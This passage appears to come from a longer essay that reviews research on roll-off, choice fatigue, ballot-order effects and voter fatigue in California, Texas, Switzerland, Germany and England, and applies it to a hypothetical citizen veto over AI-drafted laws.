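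California has no straight-party option, so such an option can't explain why voters there leave questions blank. But a similar option would be tempting on a ballot with hundreds of AI drafts, perhaps a single box to accept everything a trusted group recommends. Thornburg and colleagues give a reason to expect some voters to misunderstand what such a box covers.

### The case for skipping

Skipping a question can be sensible. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) that a voter who knows little may do best to leave a decision to those who know more, even when voting is no burden.

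Suppose two people want the same result, but only one knows which option will bring it about, and a coin toss breaks ties. If the uninformed person abstains, the right option always wins. If she votes and guesses correctly, it still wins, but if she guesses wrongly, it wins only half the time. Her vote can therefore hurt the right option's chances but never improve them. The logic is similar in a large electorate. Her vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split, and if the informed voters mostly back the right option, her vote is then more likely to hurt that option than to help it. One exception is when some people always vote for one side whatever the facts. An uninformed voter may then do better to cancel out one of their votes than to abstain.

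The size of the danger depends on the way uninformed people vote. Suppose 100 informed voters are each right 80% of the time, and varying numbers of uninformed voters join them. Everyone decides independently, and a coin flip breaks ties.

| Who votes | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 100 informed voters only | almost always |
| 100 informed, 900 tossing coins | 97% |
| 100 informed, 900 leaning 55 to 45 the wrong way | 17% |
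| 100 informed, 800 leaning 55 to 45 the wrong way | 25% |
| 100 informed, 300 leaning 55 to 45 the wrong way | 94% |

The coin-tossers split 450 to 450 on average, so the informed voters' lead of 80 to 20 usually decides the result. But a slight shared bias among the uninformed can reverse it. If 55% of them favor the wrong side, they give it a lead of 90 votes, more than the informed voters' lead of 60. If about 53% do, each side is about equally likely to win.

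The fourth row uses roughly the roll-off of Proposition 34. Even if everyone who skips is uninformed, the majority is still wrong three times out of four. Skipping fixes this only when it is much more common than on any question in the 2024 returns, as in the last row, where two thirds of the uninformed skip. In the Swiss surveys, slightly more than 40% of respondents, including some who hadn't voted, said they had found it hard to form an opinion. Yet voters left only 4.1% of the questions blank, so most people who are unsure evidently vote anyway.

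The example also favors the informed voters by assuming that their mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 rely on the same AI-written summary, which is right 80% of the time. They are then all wrong together the other 20% of the time. If 900 others vote without reading the summary, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 87% of the time, so it would be a mistake for the others to defer to the informed voters.

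### Who leaves the blanks

The argument for skipping also depends on everyone wanting the same result. Many policies have winners and losers, and a voter who skips a question gives up her say over which she will be. Sirus Dehdari and colleagues found in 2021 that people of higher socioeconomic status, older people, women and immigrants were less likely to skip one contest while voting in another.

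Suppose a draft would raise a fee that falls mainly on poorer households. Of 500 poorer voters, 300 want to veto it, and of 500 richer voters, 210 do. If everyone answers, the veto succeeds, 510 votes to 490. If a quarter of the poorer voters leave the question blank, and their views are split like those of the rest of their group, the veto fails, 435 to 440. Overall roll-off is then 12.5%, not far above that of Proposition 34. The same would happen if the two groups differed by race or education instead of income.

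It also matters whether people skip on purpose. In the surveys used by Thornburg and colleagues, straight-party voters with a college education were more likely to say they had left contests blank intentionally, while those without one were more likely to be unsure whom they had voted for. The swing voter's curse is a reason to respect intentional blanks, but someone who leaves a contest blank by accident may believe she has voted in it.

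## Does a longer ballot change how people vote?

Someone who answers every question on a long ballot may still judge the last ones less carefully than the first. San Diego County's elections offer a natural experiment to test this.

### The same question in different places

*Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) uses San Diego County's election results from 1992 to 2002. Ballots there listed candidates for federal, state and local offices first, then the statewide propositions. Everyone voted on the same propositions, but the number of offices listed above them depended on where a voter lived. For example, only half of California's state senate seats are up at each general election, so one neighbourhood might have a senate race while the next had none.

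Suppose the ballot in one precinct lists ten contests before the propositions, and the ballot in a neighbouring precinct lists the same ten plus a senate race. The first proposition is then the eleventh decision in one precinct and the twelfth in the other. If people in the second precinct skip or reject it slightly more often, the extra decision may be the cause. But the second precinct may just be more conservative, so the comparison has to allow for how each precinct usually votes. Averaging over many precincts, propositions and elections then gives the effect of one extra decision.

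Facing more decisions before a contest made people more likely to leave it blank. Those who did vote relied more on shortcuts, such as voting no on a proposition or picking the first name in a candidate race. The effect of each additional place down the ballot was small. *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections* (Matsusaka, 2016) reports it as 0.12 percentage points fewer yes votes for propositions.

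Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. An 8% drop in abstentions on California's Proposition 34 in 2024 would have lowered roll-off only from 10.2% to 9.4%. Most people who skip a question evidently have some other reason, which fits the Swiss finding that a question's importance matters more than its position.

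The 6% is more surprising. A proposition in 26th place would lose about 3 points compared with first place (25 × 0.12), which would change the result only if the yes side ended up between 47% and 50%. But a small shift in the same direction on every question will change some close results.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 6% estimate. First, no proposition in San Diego ever came first on the whole ballot, ahead of the candidates, so the estimate extends the trend to positions where nobody has observed it. Second, besides pushing the propositions down a place, an extra senate race could bring different people to the polls or put those already there in a more partisan mood.

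### A lottery in Texas and polls in California

Politicians believe that a measure's position on the ballot matters. In 2012, allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, persuaded the legislature to change the elections code so that his tax increase would be listed first among eleven propositions. Opponents accused them of rigging the ballot. John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, tested whether being listed first helps a measure.

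Across all 678 Californian propositions from 1958 to 2014, support fell by about half a percentage point with each place down the list. But for most of that period the state listed the legislature's proposals ahead of those that citizens proposed by petition, and voters approved 72% of the legislature's proposals and only 37% of the citizens'. Once Matsusaka accounted for the type of proposal, about half of the decline disappeared. The rest could reflect other differences between early and late propositions. For instance, propositions that qualify early are listed higher, and popular ideas probably qualify sooner.

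Since 1986, Texas officials have removed this problem by drawing lots for each proposition's place on the ballot, so popular ideas are as likely to land at the bottom as at the top. Among 240 propositions from 1986 to 2015, the correlation between place and support was almost zero (−0.01).

California does not order its propositions by lottery, so Matsusaka used opinion polls. For 242 propositions, he compared the yes share on election day with the yes share in the last Field Poll, a regular survey of the state's voters. The pollsters asked about only some of the propositions on each ballot, and often in a different order, so people's answers should not depend much on a proposition's place on the ballot. If a low place reduces the yes share, propositions at the bottom should lose more support between the poll and the election than those at the top. Propositions lost 6 points on average, but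 those lower down did not reliably lose more.

| Comparison | Change in yes share per place down, in points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, same proposition in different precincts | −0.12 | |
| Texas, all propositions | −0.03 | −0.31 to 0.25 |
| Texas, propositions on the same ballot | +0.20 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| California, election compared with poll | −0.07 | −0.31 to 0.17 |

Each range is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. Two of the three include the San Diego estimate, and the third only just excludes it. Matsusaka's data therefore rule out a large effect of order but are too imprecise to distinguish an effect of 0.12 from zero. Support for the 240 Texas propositions varied so much, from 30% to 94%, that a difference of a tenth of a point per place would be hard to detect. Each San Diego comparison is within a single proposition, which removes most of this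 variation.

Matsusaka did find a clear pattern of lower support on longer ballots. Each additional proposition was associated with about 0.3 points less support for every proposition on a Californian ballot and 0.4 points less on a Texan one, regardless of position on the list. But ballot length is not random, and he considers this estimate weaker evidence of cause and effect than his estimate for ballot order. Perhaps short ballots contain only strong proposals, while long ones also include some weak ones. That would be somewhat harder to square with the California figure, because he compared the votes there with a poll in which weak proposals should already have done badly. Still, weak proposals may also lose more support once a campaign against them begins.

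### How both results could be right

In Augenblick and Nicholson's study, the whole block of propositions moved up or down the ballot, whereas the Texas lottery reshuffles propositions within the block. The two changes would have the same effect if everyone worked from top to bottom. But a voter might arrive with a list of three propositions she cares about, answer those first, then rush through the rest. Shuffling the propositions would not change her votes, but if ten candidate races had already tired her, she might give less thought to every proposition, including her three.

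Matsusaka similarly suggests that length could matter when order does not because voters might study a few key propositions and vote no on the others. He also offers a simpler explanation, that people resent a long ballot and reject more of everything on it, even if they are not tired.

The elections differ as well. Texans usually vote on technical amendments to their constitution in odd-numbered years, when there is no major race on the ballot. They make fewer decisions before reaching the first proposition, and the people who turn out for such an election probably take more interest in it than the average voter. The Californian propositions in the polls were mostly controversial. Many people would have decided how to vote on them before seeing a ballot, so fatigue should have less effect on those votes.

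Close results are also rarer in Texas than in San Diego, with the average Texas proposition winning 63% of the vote. Using his simplest Texas estimate, Matsusaka calculates that only one of the 240 propositions would have passed instead of failing if all had been at the top of the ballot. An effect of the same size could easily reverse more results in San Diego.

A citizen veto over a long list of drafts would resemble the San Diego case more than the Texas one, since people would have made many other decisions before reaching most of the drafts. Randomizing the order, as Texas does, would still be worthwhile because it takes very little effort and prevents a drafter from choosing which proposals voters reach when they are tired. But it would only spread the effects of fatigue evenly across the drafts, not remove them, because some draft always has to come last.

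### Which way a tired voter leans

Matsusaka sketches two explanations from earlier research for why tired voters might vote no rather than leave the question blank. One is that people who face a yes-or-no question begin by searching their memory for reasons to say yes, and come up with fewer as they tire. The other is that tired people become wary of risk and stick with what they already have.

The two explanations predict the same thing for a Californian proposition, because a no vote also keeps the law as it was. They could differ for a citizen veto. Suppose the ballot asks, "Should this draft be struck out?" before the draft takes effect. Voters who run out of reasons to say yes would strike out fewer drafts, while voters who stick with the existing law would strike out more. If the draft were already in force, like a British instrument under the negative procedure, both explanations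 would predict fewer vetoes.

The same tired voters might therefore tend to approve everything under one set of rules and reject everything under another. Neither San Diego nor Texas voters faced a ballot worded as a veto, so their votes can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test the explanations with a simple experiment, asking half of the participants whether to approve a draft and the other half whether to reject it.

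### Swiss voters and their preferences

A shift towards no is only one way in which a long ballot could spoil people's judgement. They could also make more mistakes in both directions. Selb (2007), in *Supersized Votes*, looked for this in surveys taken after Swiss referendums. An ordinary statistical model of voting predicts each vote from the person's political preferences plus random error, and assumes that the error is equally large for everybody. Peter Selb used a model in which the error can grow with the length of the ballot. In simplified form,

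probability of voting yes = Φ(v ÷ σ)

where v measures how strongly the voter's preferences favour the proposal, σ is the size of the random error, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If v is 1 and σ is 1, the voter says yes 84% of the time. If σ doubles, that falls to 69%. As σ keeps growing, her vote approaches a coin toss.

Selb found that longer ballots make it harder for people to turn their political preferences into consistent votes. This comes close to measuring discrimination, because voters whose choices depend less on their own views are worse at telling a draft they'd want from one they wouldn't.

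Random errors mostly cancel out in a large electorate unless voters also share a lean. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of voters favour a draft and 45% oppose it, all equally strongly. The draft wins 53.4% of the vote if σ is 1, and still passes with 51.9% if σ is 2. If it is then moved twenty places down the ballot and loses 0.12 percentage points per place, it passes with 51.0% when σ is 1 but fails with 49.5% when σ is 2.

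The length of a Swiss ballot isn't random either, because the federal government decides which national questions go to a vote on the same day and tends to put the most important ones on a ballot by themselves. People have probably thought less about the questions that are grouped together, so their votes on those questions might follow their preferences less closely even if each had its own ballot.

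### When the cantons add questions

*Overstrained Citizens?* (Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing Swiss voters who face the same federal question on ballots of different lengths. Switzerland's 26 cantons, the equivalent of American states, hold their own referendums, often on the same day as the federal ones. One voter may therefore have five cantonal questions to answer while a voter in another canton has none. The cantons appear to schedule their referendums without regard to the federal ballot, and some have legal deadlines that leave them little choice of date.

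Stutzer and colleagues used data on more than 3,500 propositions and surveys from 1981 to 2015 to check whether people could describe what each federal proposition was about. The share who could was 2.2 percentage points lower when there were five or more cantonal propositions on the same day than when there were none. Their paper gives the overall share as 86% in one place and 76% in another, but the difference is small relative to either figure.

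Voters' knowledge of a federal proposition was about 8 points higher when it was the only one on the ballot than when it was one of four or more. Most of that gap was between one proposition and two, and it may exist because questions that get their own voting day are more important. Knowledge did not clearly differ between ballots with two federal propositions and those with four or more.

Stutzer and colleagues found no consistent shift towards the status quo on longer ballots, and voters did not follow the parties at either political extreme more often. They also found that, if anything, people who had voted on many questions in the previous twelve months knew slightly more about the next one.

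The lack of a shift in Stutzer and colleagues' results is consistent with Selb's findings. If a long ballot makes some people vote yes by mistake and just as many vote no by mistake, individual votes become less reliable but the total barely changes. Their result is harder to reconcile with the San Diego study, where the total did change. Stutzer and colleagues point to ballot length to explain the difference, since voters in San Diego faced between 11 and more than 30 choices.

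The way people vote may matter just as much. Swiss citizens get their ballot papers in advance, with official booklets that explain each proposition, and fill them in at home. More than 80% now vote by post. Someone who gets tired partway through can finish later. Most San Diegans in the 1990s voted at a polling place, where they had to finish in one go, perhaps with a queue behind them.

### Who turns up

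Knowledge among voters can also fall because different people vote. *Concurrent Elections, the Calculus of Voting, and Political Decisions* (Schmid 2016, preliminary draft) compares cantons that elected their own parliament on the day of a federal vote with cantons that voted on the same federal propositions but held no such election that day. The data cover 244 votes between 1981 and 2010.

Holding an election on the same day raised turnout on the federal propositions by 8.4 percentage points among the people surveyed. Voters on those days were 6.1 points more likely to find the decision difficult and 3.1 points less likely to be able to give both the title and the content of the proposition, although they had looked at slightly more sources of information. In official counts, the share of blank votes rose by 0.4 points. The survey showed no such effect, probably because people who answer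 surveys about politics are more interested in it than most.

A calculation with Schmid's own figures suggests that the loss of knowledge may come from the newcomers rather than from overload. Turnout in the survey was 63%, so the newcomers made up about 12% of voters when there was an election on the same day. Of the people who normally voted, 67.6% knew the proposition well, compared with 42.0% of those who normally did not. If the newcomers knew as little as a typical non-voter, the average would drop by about 3 points, almost exactly the loss Schmid found, even if nobody else knew any less than before.

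A popular contest on the same ballot as a set of AI drafts might therefore lower the average voter's knowledge by drawing in less informed people, without making any individual a worse judge. Whether this harms the outcome depends on whether the newcomers lean the same way, as in the earlier example of uninformed voters who outnumber informed ones.

### Complicated questions

The length of the ballot seems to matter less than how complicated each question is. *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias* (Hessami and Resnjanskij, 2018) covers 223 Swiss federal referendums between 1981 and 2010, and measures complexity by the number of words the official booklet used to explain and debate each proposition. Raising a proposition's complexity from the 10th to the 90th percentile lowered its support by 5.6 percentage points. If all the propositions had been that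 much more complicated, another 12% of them would have failed.

Complicated propositions also keep some people from voting, and these tend to be people who would have voted no. Survey data on votes cover only those who took part, so analyzing voters alone gives the wrong estimate of the effect of complexity. Hessami and Resnjanskij estimated the decision to vote and the vote itself together, and found that ignoring the decision to vote would overstate complexity's effect on the result by almost half. Their method requires a factor that affects whether people vote but not how they vote, and they used the closeness of the result. It is debatable whether closeness meets this requirement, because a close race may also come with more intense campaigning that changes people's minds.

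Complexity had a greater effect on people with less education, who were more likely both to stay away and to vote no. People who had read the booklet and people who hadn't reacted about equally, so the booklet's length seems to reflect something about the proposition itself. It may reflect the proposition's scope as well as its difficulty. Sweeping reforms often come with long explanations, and they give people more things to dislike. A voter can understand such a law and still reject it because she objects to one clause.

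At 0.12 points a place, a proposition would have to move 47 places down a San Diego ballot to lose 5.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different countries and methods, but it suggests that an AI drafter would help voters more by simplifying each proposal than by moving it up the ballot. Splitting a complicated proposal into simple ones would help less, because it lengthens the ballot. If one proposal became ten, Matsusaka's estimate for California implies that support for everything on the ballot would fall by 2.7 points, assuming that ballot length causes the drop.

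### Is it fatigue?

The San Diego results show that people vote differently after more decisions, but mental exhaustion is only one possible reason. A voter may run out of time. She may also see thirty contests on the ballot and decide in advance to think about only the first ten.

*Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) offers evidence that voters weigh the effort of paying attention against the benefit. California uses a random alphabet to order the candidates in local races. In 23,000 contests from 1996 to 2023, being listed first added 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. The bonus was close to zero in races for mayor but reached 4 points in some obscure races, such as those for local finance officers, which suggests that voters pay more attention to races they think matter.

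Obscure offices also tend to come later on the ballot, so fatigue from earlier decisions could account for part of the difference. The two explanations are compatible, because if thinking gets harder as people tire, they'll save the effort for the questions they care about most.

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, analysed more than 1,100 rulings by eight judges. The share of prisoners who got a favourable ruling fell from about 65% to almost zero during a session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The decision-fatigue explanation is that tired judges choose the safe option of keeping the prisoner where he is.

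That same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and such prisoners win less often whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. In 2016, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with a run of short refusals. His simulations showed that this planning could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue.

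Ego depletion is an older theory of why decisions would wear people out. It holds that self-control and deliberate choice draw on a single limited resource. In the 1998 experiments that made it famous, Roy Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students in front of fresh chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. The students limited to radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those allowed the cookies kept going for about 19.

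Larger tests have mostly failed to find the effect. A project led by Martin Hagger in 2016 ran one version in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Kathleen Vohs, one of the theory's main proponents, led another with 36 laboratories, and its main analysis, published in 2021, also found no clear effect. A third project found a small one. These results cast doubt on the usual explanation for what happened in San Diego, but not on what happened there, because the laboratories tested short self-control tasks, which are very different from spending an hour on a ballot.

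Recent field studies disagree. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare*, by David Andersson and colleagues (2025), found no sign that nurses on a Swedish medical telephone line resorted to easier decisions as their work wore on. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, which prevents them from choosing the method that gives the most interesting answer. But the finding may not apply to voters, because nurses are trained, take breaks and have a professional duty to each caller.

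*Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, by Christina Brown and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment with about 1,600 Indian primary-school pupils. The pupils did worse as a test went on, but those who had practised concentrating for long stretches declined 22% less. If voters are like these children, practice would help them with long lists. But a bored citizen can stop, while the children had no choice about how long the test lasted.

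A better test could use ballots themselves to compare people who vote at home over several days with people who vote at a polling place. If fatigue causes the effect of position, the effect should be smaller among people voting at home, because they can take breaks. The comparison would have to account for differences between the two groups, since older people are more likely to vote by mail. If the effect were just as strong at home, lack of interest would be the more plausible explanation.

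### The longest ballots studied

All of this evidence comes from ballots with at most a few dozen questions.

| Study | Place and period | Decisions on one ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Nicholson | San Diego County, 1992–2002 | From 11 to more than 30, including offices |
| Matsusaka | Texas, 1986–2015 | 1 to 27 propositions |
| Matsusaka | California, 1958–2014 | 1 to 29 propositions, plus offices |
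| Stutzer and colleagues | Switzerland, 1981–2015 | 1 to 9 federal propositions, plus cantonal ones |
| Schmid | Switzerland, 1981–2010 | 1 to 9 federal propositions, plus a cantonal election in some cantons |

The evidence is thin even at the upper end of these ranges. Few propositions in Texas or California appeared below fifteenth place on the ballot, and only about a tenth of the Swiss survey responses came from days with four or more cantonal propositions. Californians faced 48 propositions in a single election in 1914, long before anyone surveyed voters about ballot propositions.

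An AI drafter that wrote 3,000 proposals a year would make ballots far longer than this. Switzerland sets aside four voting days a year, so each ballot would have 750 proposals. At 0.12 points per place on the ballot, the last proposal would get 90 points less support than the first. That is absurd, so the San Diego estimate must stop holding somewhere between thirty questions and several hundred. Voters might give up long before the end, or they might let someone they trust decide all their votes.

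Weekly votes would reduce each ballot to about 58 items, still twice as many as the longest list of propositions in these studies. The country would have to vote on 333 days of the year to keep each ballot to nine items, the most that Swiss voters have faced in federal votes on one day.

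## Do frequent votes lower turnout?

Holding more voting days would keep each ballot short, but it might also lower turnout, an effect called voter fatigue. Unlike choice fatigue, voter fatigue affects whether people vote at all.

Switzerland holds referendums on three or four Sundays a year. Only 46.7% of eligible citizens voted in its 2023 federal elections, according to Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland*, while about nine in ten Australians voted in their last general election. Comparing the two countries can't show how much of this gap comes from frequent voting, because the law requires Australians to vote, and the Swiss also skip elections because the parties in government rarely change afterwards.

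Theorists disagree about whether frequent votes raise or lower turnout. Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023) describe two camps in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*. Participatory theorists such as Carole Pateman think people learn to take part by taking part, so more votes should raise turnout. Others, including Arend Lijphart, blame frequent elections for low turnout in Switzerland and the United States.

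English local elections allow a closer comparison. Hanretty's *Unitarisation and learning to vote without staggering* takes it from the political scientists Colin Rallings, Michael Thrasher and Galina Borisyuk. London's 32 boroughs elect their whole council every four years. The 36 metropolitan boroughs around other large English cities provide the same services but elect a third of their council at a time, in most years. Turnout is consistently higher in London for local elections but lower for general elections, so Londoners aren't simply keener voters. The reason may be that each London election matters more, rather than that Londoners are less tired of voting. Electing a whole council can put a new party in charge, while electing a third of it often can't.

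A natural experiment gives better evidence. It compares people who face the same contest on the same day but have been to the polls at different times beforehand, for reasons unrelated to their interest in politics.

### Staggered elections in Hesse

Garmann (2017), in *Election frequency, choice fatigue, and voter turnout*, found such a case in the German state of Hesse. For each federal, state, European or municipal council election, all 426 municipalities vote on the same day. But the dates of mayoral elections differ between municipalities, and the dates of administrator elections differ between the 26 districts that hold them. One town may have elected its mayor three weeks before a state election, and another two years before it. Garmann compared turnout in the shared elections with the number of days since the last mayoral or district election. He allowed for each municipality's usual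 turnout and for anything that raised turnout in an election across the state.

Turnout was lower when two elections fell close together, and the drop was larger in elections that voters consider less important. Federal elections, which voters consider the most important, showed no effect.

Kostelka and colleagues reanalysed Garmann's data in their paper's appendices and disputed his null result. His method assumes that every extra day between elections has the same effect, so a gap of 110 days instead of 10 counts the same as a gap of 700 instead of 600. If fatigue wears off within months, this hides most of it. They instead tested whether turnout was lower when a local election had been held in the previous 100 days, as in about 6% of cases. Turnout in those federal elections was 0.43 percentage points lower, and 0.88 points lower once they added the 2013 election, which Garmann had left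 out because it coincided with a state election.

Changing the measure after a null result deserves some suspicion, because a researcher who tries enough cut-offs will eventually find an effect. But a version with no cut-off, in which the effect fades smoothly over time, also showed a clear drop in turnout. Kostelka and colleagues' largest estimate, that a vote held 100 days before a federal election lowers turnout in that election by almost 1.1 percentage points, is less secure. To count statewide votes, they had to stop comparing towns within the same federal election, so the estimate may also reflect other differences between federal elections, such as how close the race was.

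### One running total

Kostelka and colleagues make a broader claim than Garmann's, that every separately held vote adds to a single total, and that a high total lowers turnout even in national parliamentary elections. They built a database of the significant elections and referendums in 22 European democracies from 1939 to 2019, and used it to explain turnout in 320 parliamentary elections. In simplified form, the total is

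F = e<sup>−t₁</sup> + e<sup>−t₂</sup> + e<sup>−t₃</sup> + …

where each t is the number of years since an earlier vote. A vote held yesterday adds almost 1 to the total, a vote six months ago adds 0.61, and a vote two years ago adds only 0.14.

When F was one unit higher, turnout was 2.88 percentage points lower. A single vote a year ago would therefore lower turnout today by about 1.1 points. The analysis compares each country mainly with its own past and allows for its long-term trend, so a lasting difference between Danes and Poles, for example, can't produce the result. The estimate stayed between 2.6 and 3.1 points whichever country Kostelka and colleagues left out. It is still a correlation, and a political crisis could both bring extra elections and put people off voting.

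They also estimated the effect separately for each kind of earlier vote:

| Earlier votes | Fall in turnout per unit of F, in points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| National elections | 3.6 | 1.5 to 5.7 |
| European Parliament elections | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.6 |
| Regional and local elections | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.6 |
| Referendums | 2.0 | 0.1 to 3.9 |

The ranges overlap so much that the effects could all be equal, as the idea of a single total implies, but they could also differ a good deal. A citizen veto would consist of referendums, whose estimated effect is the smallest and only just distinguishable from zero.

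Fatigue might also lower turnout more in votes on drafts than in parliamentary elections. Recent national elections lowered turnout by 3.9 points per unit in municipal elections and by 6.4 in European ones. The estimate for referendums is 5.2 points, but it is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Switzerland is not among the 22 countries, but the formula gives a rough idea of how much its voting calendar might affect turnout. Four evenly spaced voting days a year produce a total of about 3.5, slightly more than the highest value in the data and 2.8 more than the average. That implies turnout about 8 points below average. Swiss turnout in 2023 was about 29 points below the average for the 320 elections, so on this estimate frequent voting explains less than a third of the gap. For weekly votes, the formula predicts an impossible fall of more than 100 points, so it can't hold at the pace an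 AI drafter might require.

### A general election after local elections

The second natural experiment comes from England, where 317 of the 533 parliamentary constituencies had local elections five weeks before the 2017 general election. Compared with 2015, general-election turnout rose by 3.7 points in the constituencies without local elections and by 2.4 points in those with them, a difference of 1.3 points.

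Turnout in 2017 was 1.8 points higher in the constituencies that had just held local elections, because most of them are in the counties, where people vote more than in the cities. That figure alone would suggest that the extra vote raised turnout, but the same constituencies led by about 3 points in 2010, 2015 and 2019. The smaller lead in 2017 fits fatigue, though something else about that year could have narrowed the gap, such as a campaign that appealed especially to city voters. When Kostelka and colleagues allowed for party support, the Brexit vote and changes in the number of registered voters, the estimated drop in the lead fell from 1.3 points to 0.5.

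### Campaigns that stop working

Kostelka and colleagues also used surveys of 75,183 people in 64 elections. In 31 of the elections, the survey asked whether a party had contacted the respondent during the campaign. With no recent votes, people contacted by a party had about 67% higher odds of voting than people who weren't. With a total of 1, their odds were only about 32% higher. Parties did not contact people noticeably less often when votes were frequent, so the drop seems to come from how people responded. However, parties choose whom to contact, and may choose differently when votes are frequent.

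This could matter more to a veto than losing a percentage point or two of turnout. If the few voters who spot bad drafts have to mobilize everyone else every month, fewer people may respond each time.

### Excuses for staying home

By Downs's arithmetic, hardly anyone should bother to vote. Political scientists usually solve this puzzle by adding a term D for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. People then vote if

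p × B + D > C

where C is the cost of voting. Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, suggests that the duty has limits. People may think a good citizen should vote, but only as long as the demands are reasonable.

He tested this on 12,221 people in Czechia, France, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. They read about Peter, a regular voter who felt busy at work and missed a parliamentary election. Some read that it was the only election that year, and others that Peter had already voted in one or three other elections that year. They then rated his decision from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable).

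In Kostelka's results, the average rating was 4.48 when there had been no other election, 4.63 after one and 4.89 after three. The type of earlier election (presidential, municipal or European) made no clear difference. People who saw voting as a duty or were interested in politics judged Peter more harshly, but extra elections softened their view about as much as anyone else's.

A rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale is small, and respondents were giving an opinion about Peter, not deciding whether to vote themselves. Kostelka argues that the real effect may be larger, since people excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others. One weakness of the design is that Peter voted in all the extra elections, so respondents may have excused him because of his good record rather than the crowded calendar. A version in which he skipped all four elections would help separate the two explanations.

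### Who drops out

The political scientist Jeffrey Nonnemacher found that turnout in European Parliament elections was lower after frequent national votes, and that the drop was larger among some people than others, which can change the make-up of the electorate. From 1979 to 2014, each additional national vote since the previous European election was associated with turnout about 1.5 percentage points lower. His model predicts 52% turnout after one national vote and 42% after seven, the number that Ireland and Slovenia each held between 2009 and 2014.

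He then looked at a survey taken after the 2019 election. Among people with little interest in politics, the likelihood of voting fell from 79.9% when there had been no national votes in the previous five years to 63% when there had been seven. Among people with high interest, it fell by only 3.9 points.

Those levels overstate turnout, which was 50.7% in 2019. People tend to exaggerate their participation, and voters are also more likely than non-voters to answer such surveys, as Sciarini and Goldberg (2015) point out in *Lost on the Way*. The least interested people may have skipped both the election and the survey. National votes were also not randomly assigned to countries, so Irish and Slovenian voters may differ from others in ways unrelated to when their countries held votes.

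Turnout across the EU rose by 8 points between 2014 and 2019, even though several countries held many national votes in that period. Nonnemacher takes this as a sign that interest in an election can outweigh fatigue. Technical rules drafted by an AI would seldom attract such interest.

### Taking turns

Low turnout in one vote does not necessarily mean that most people have stopped voting. If turnout is 45% each time, the voters could be the same people every time or a different group on each occasion. Finding out which requires tracking individuals across several votes.

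Since 1996, the canton of Geneva has kept records of who took part in each vote. Its electoral register gives each voter an anonymous code, so researchers can track each person's participation without relying on people's memories. According to Swissinfo, Andreas Goldberg and his colleagues found that over about 30 voting days, roughly 10% of citizens voted every time, 10% never voted and 80% voted sometimes.

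In *Taking Turns at the Ballot Box*, Dermont (2016) followed individuals in a Swiss commune across 15 ballot decisions and also found that most took part selectively. Sciarini, Cappelletti and colleagues (2015) found the same in *The Underexplored Species*, which matched official turnout records to survey answers. According to Swissinfo, the Swiss pollster Claude Longchamp gives a different split, in which a quarter always vote, a quarter never vote and half decide by issue. A split like his could result from counting fewer votes, because it is easier to take part in five votes out of five than in thirty out of thirty.

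The 80% includes both people who missed only one of the thirty votes and people who voted in only one. If every citizen had an independent 45% chance of voting each time, almost nobody would vote all thirty times or not at all. But a fifth of citizens did one or the other, which shows that habit is strong, even in a country where most people vote sometimes.

Some evidence supports the hopeful interpretation that people turn up for the questions they care about. Goldberg and Pascal Sciarini found that people are more likely to vote when they consider a question important. In June 2026, 58.9% of Swiss voters turned out to vote on an initiative to limit immigration. Goldberg, Lanz and Sciarini examined more than 40 votes and found that intense campaigns have the largest effect on selective voters, though the most intense ones mobilise frequent abstainers almost as strongly.

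But selective voters tend to have little interest in politics, little political knowledge and no strong party allegiance, much like people who never vote, according to Swissinfo. So they don't seem to be specialists who wait for their subject to come up. They may vote on a question they know little about after an intense campaign, and stay home for one that affects them directly if the campaign is quiet.

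Goldberg thinks low turnout becomes a problem only when some groups never take part. The legal scholar Léonie Marti replies that this is already happening, because the same groups always stay away. She doesn't object when people skip a vote on purpose, but she does object when they stay away because the number and difficulty of the questions have overwhelmed them.

This absence may change fewer results than one would expect. Swiss surveys also ask non-voters their opinion, so researchers can compare the official result with the majority view among everyone surveyed. Arndt Leininger's doctoral dissertation reports that the two agreed more often than not, and that agreement increased only slightly with turnout, even though people of higher status were more likely to vote. The comparison is limited because the surveys probably miss the non-voters who are least interested in politics.

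### What a veto loses

The gap that Nonnemacher found would rarely change the outcome of a veto vote. Suppose half of all citizens have little interest in politics and 60% of them want to veto a draft, compared with 42% of the other half. If turnout is 80% in the first group and 90% in the second, the veto passes with 50.5% of the vote. If turnout drops to 63% and 86%, the veto fails with 49.6%. Support shifts by less than one point, even though the two groups differ by 18 points. But if weekly votes pushed turnout down to 20% and 70%, support would fall to 46%, and a shift that large could change the outcome of votes that aren't as close.

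People who keep voting would probably know more about politics, but that doesn't help when a draft favours people like them. They could review such drafts with full attention and still approve them, and those who had stopped voting wouldn't be there to object.

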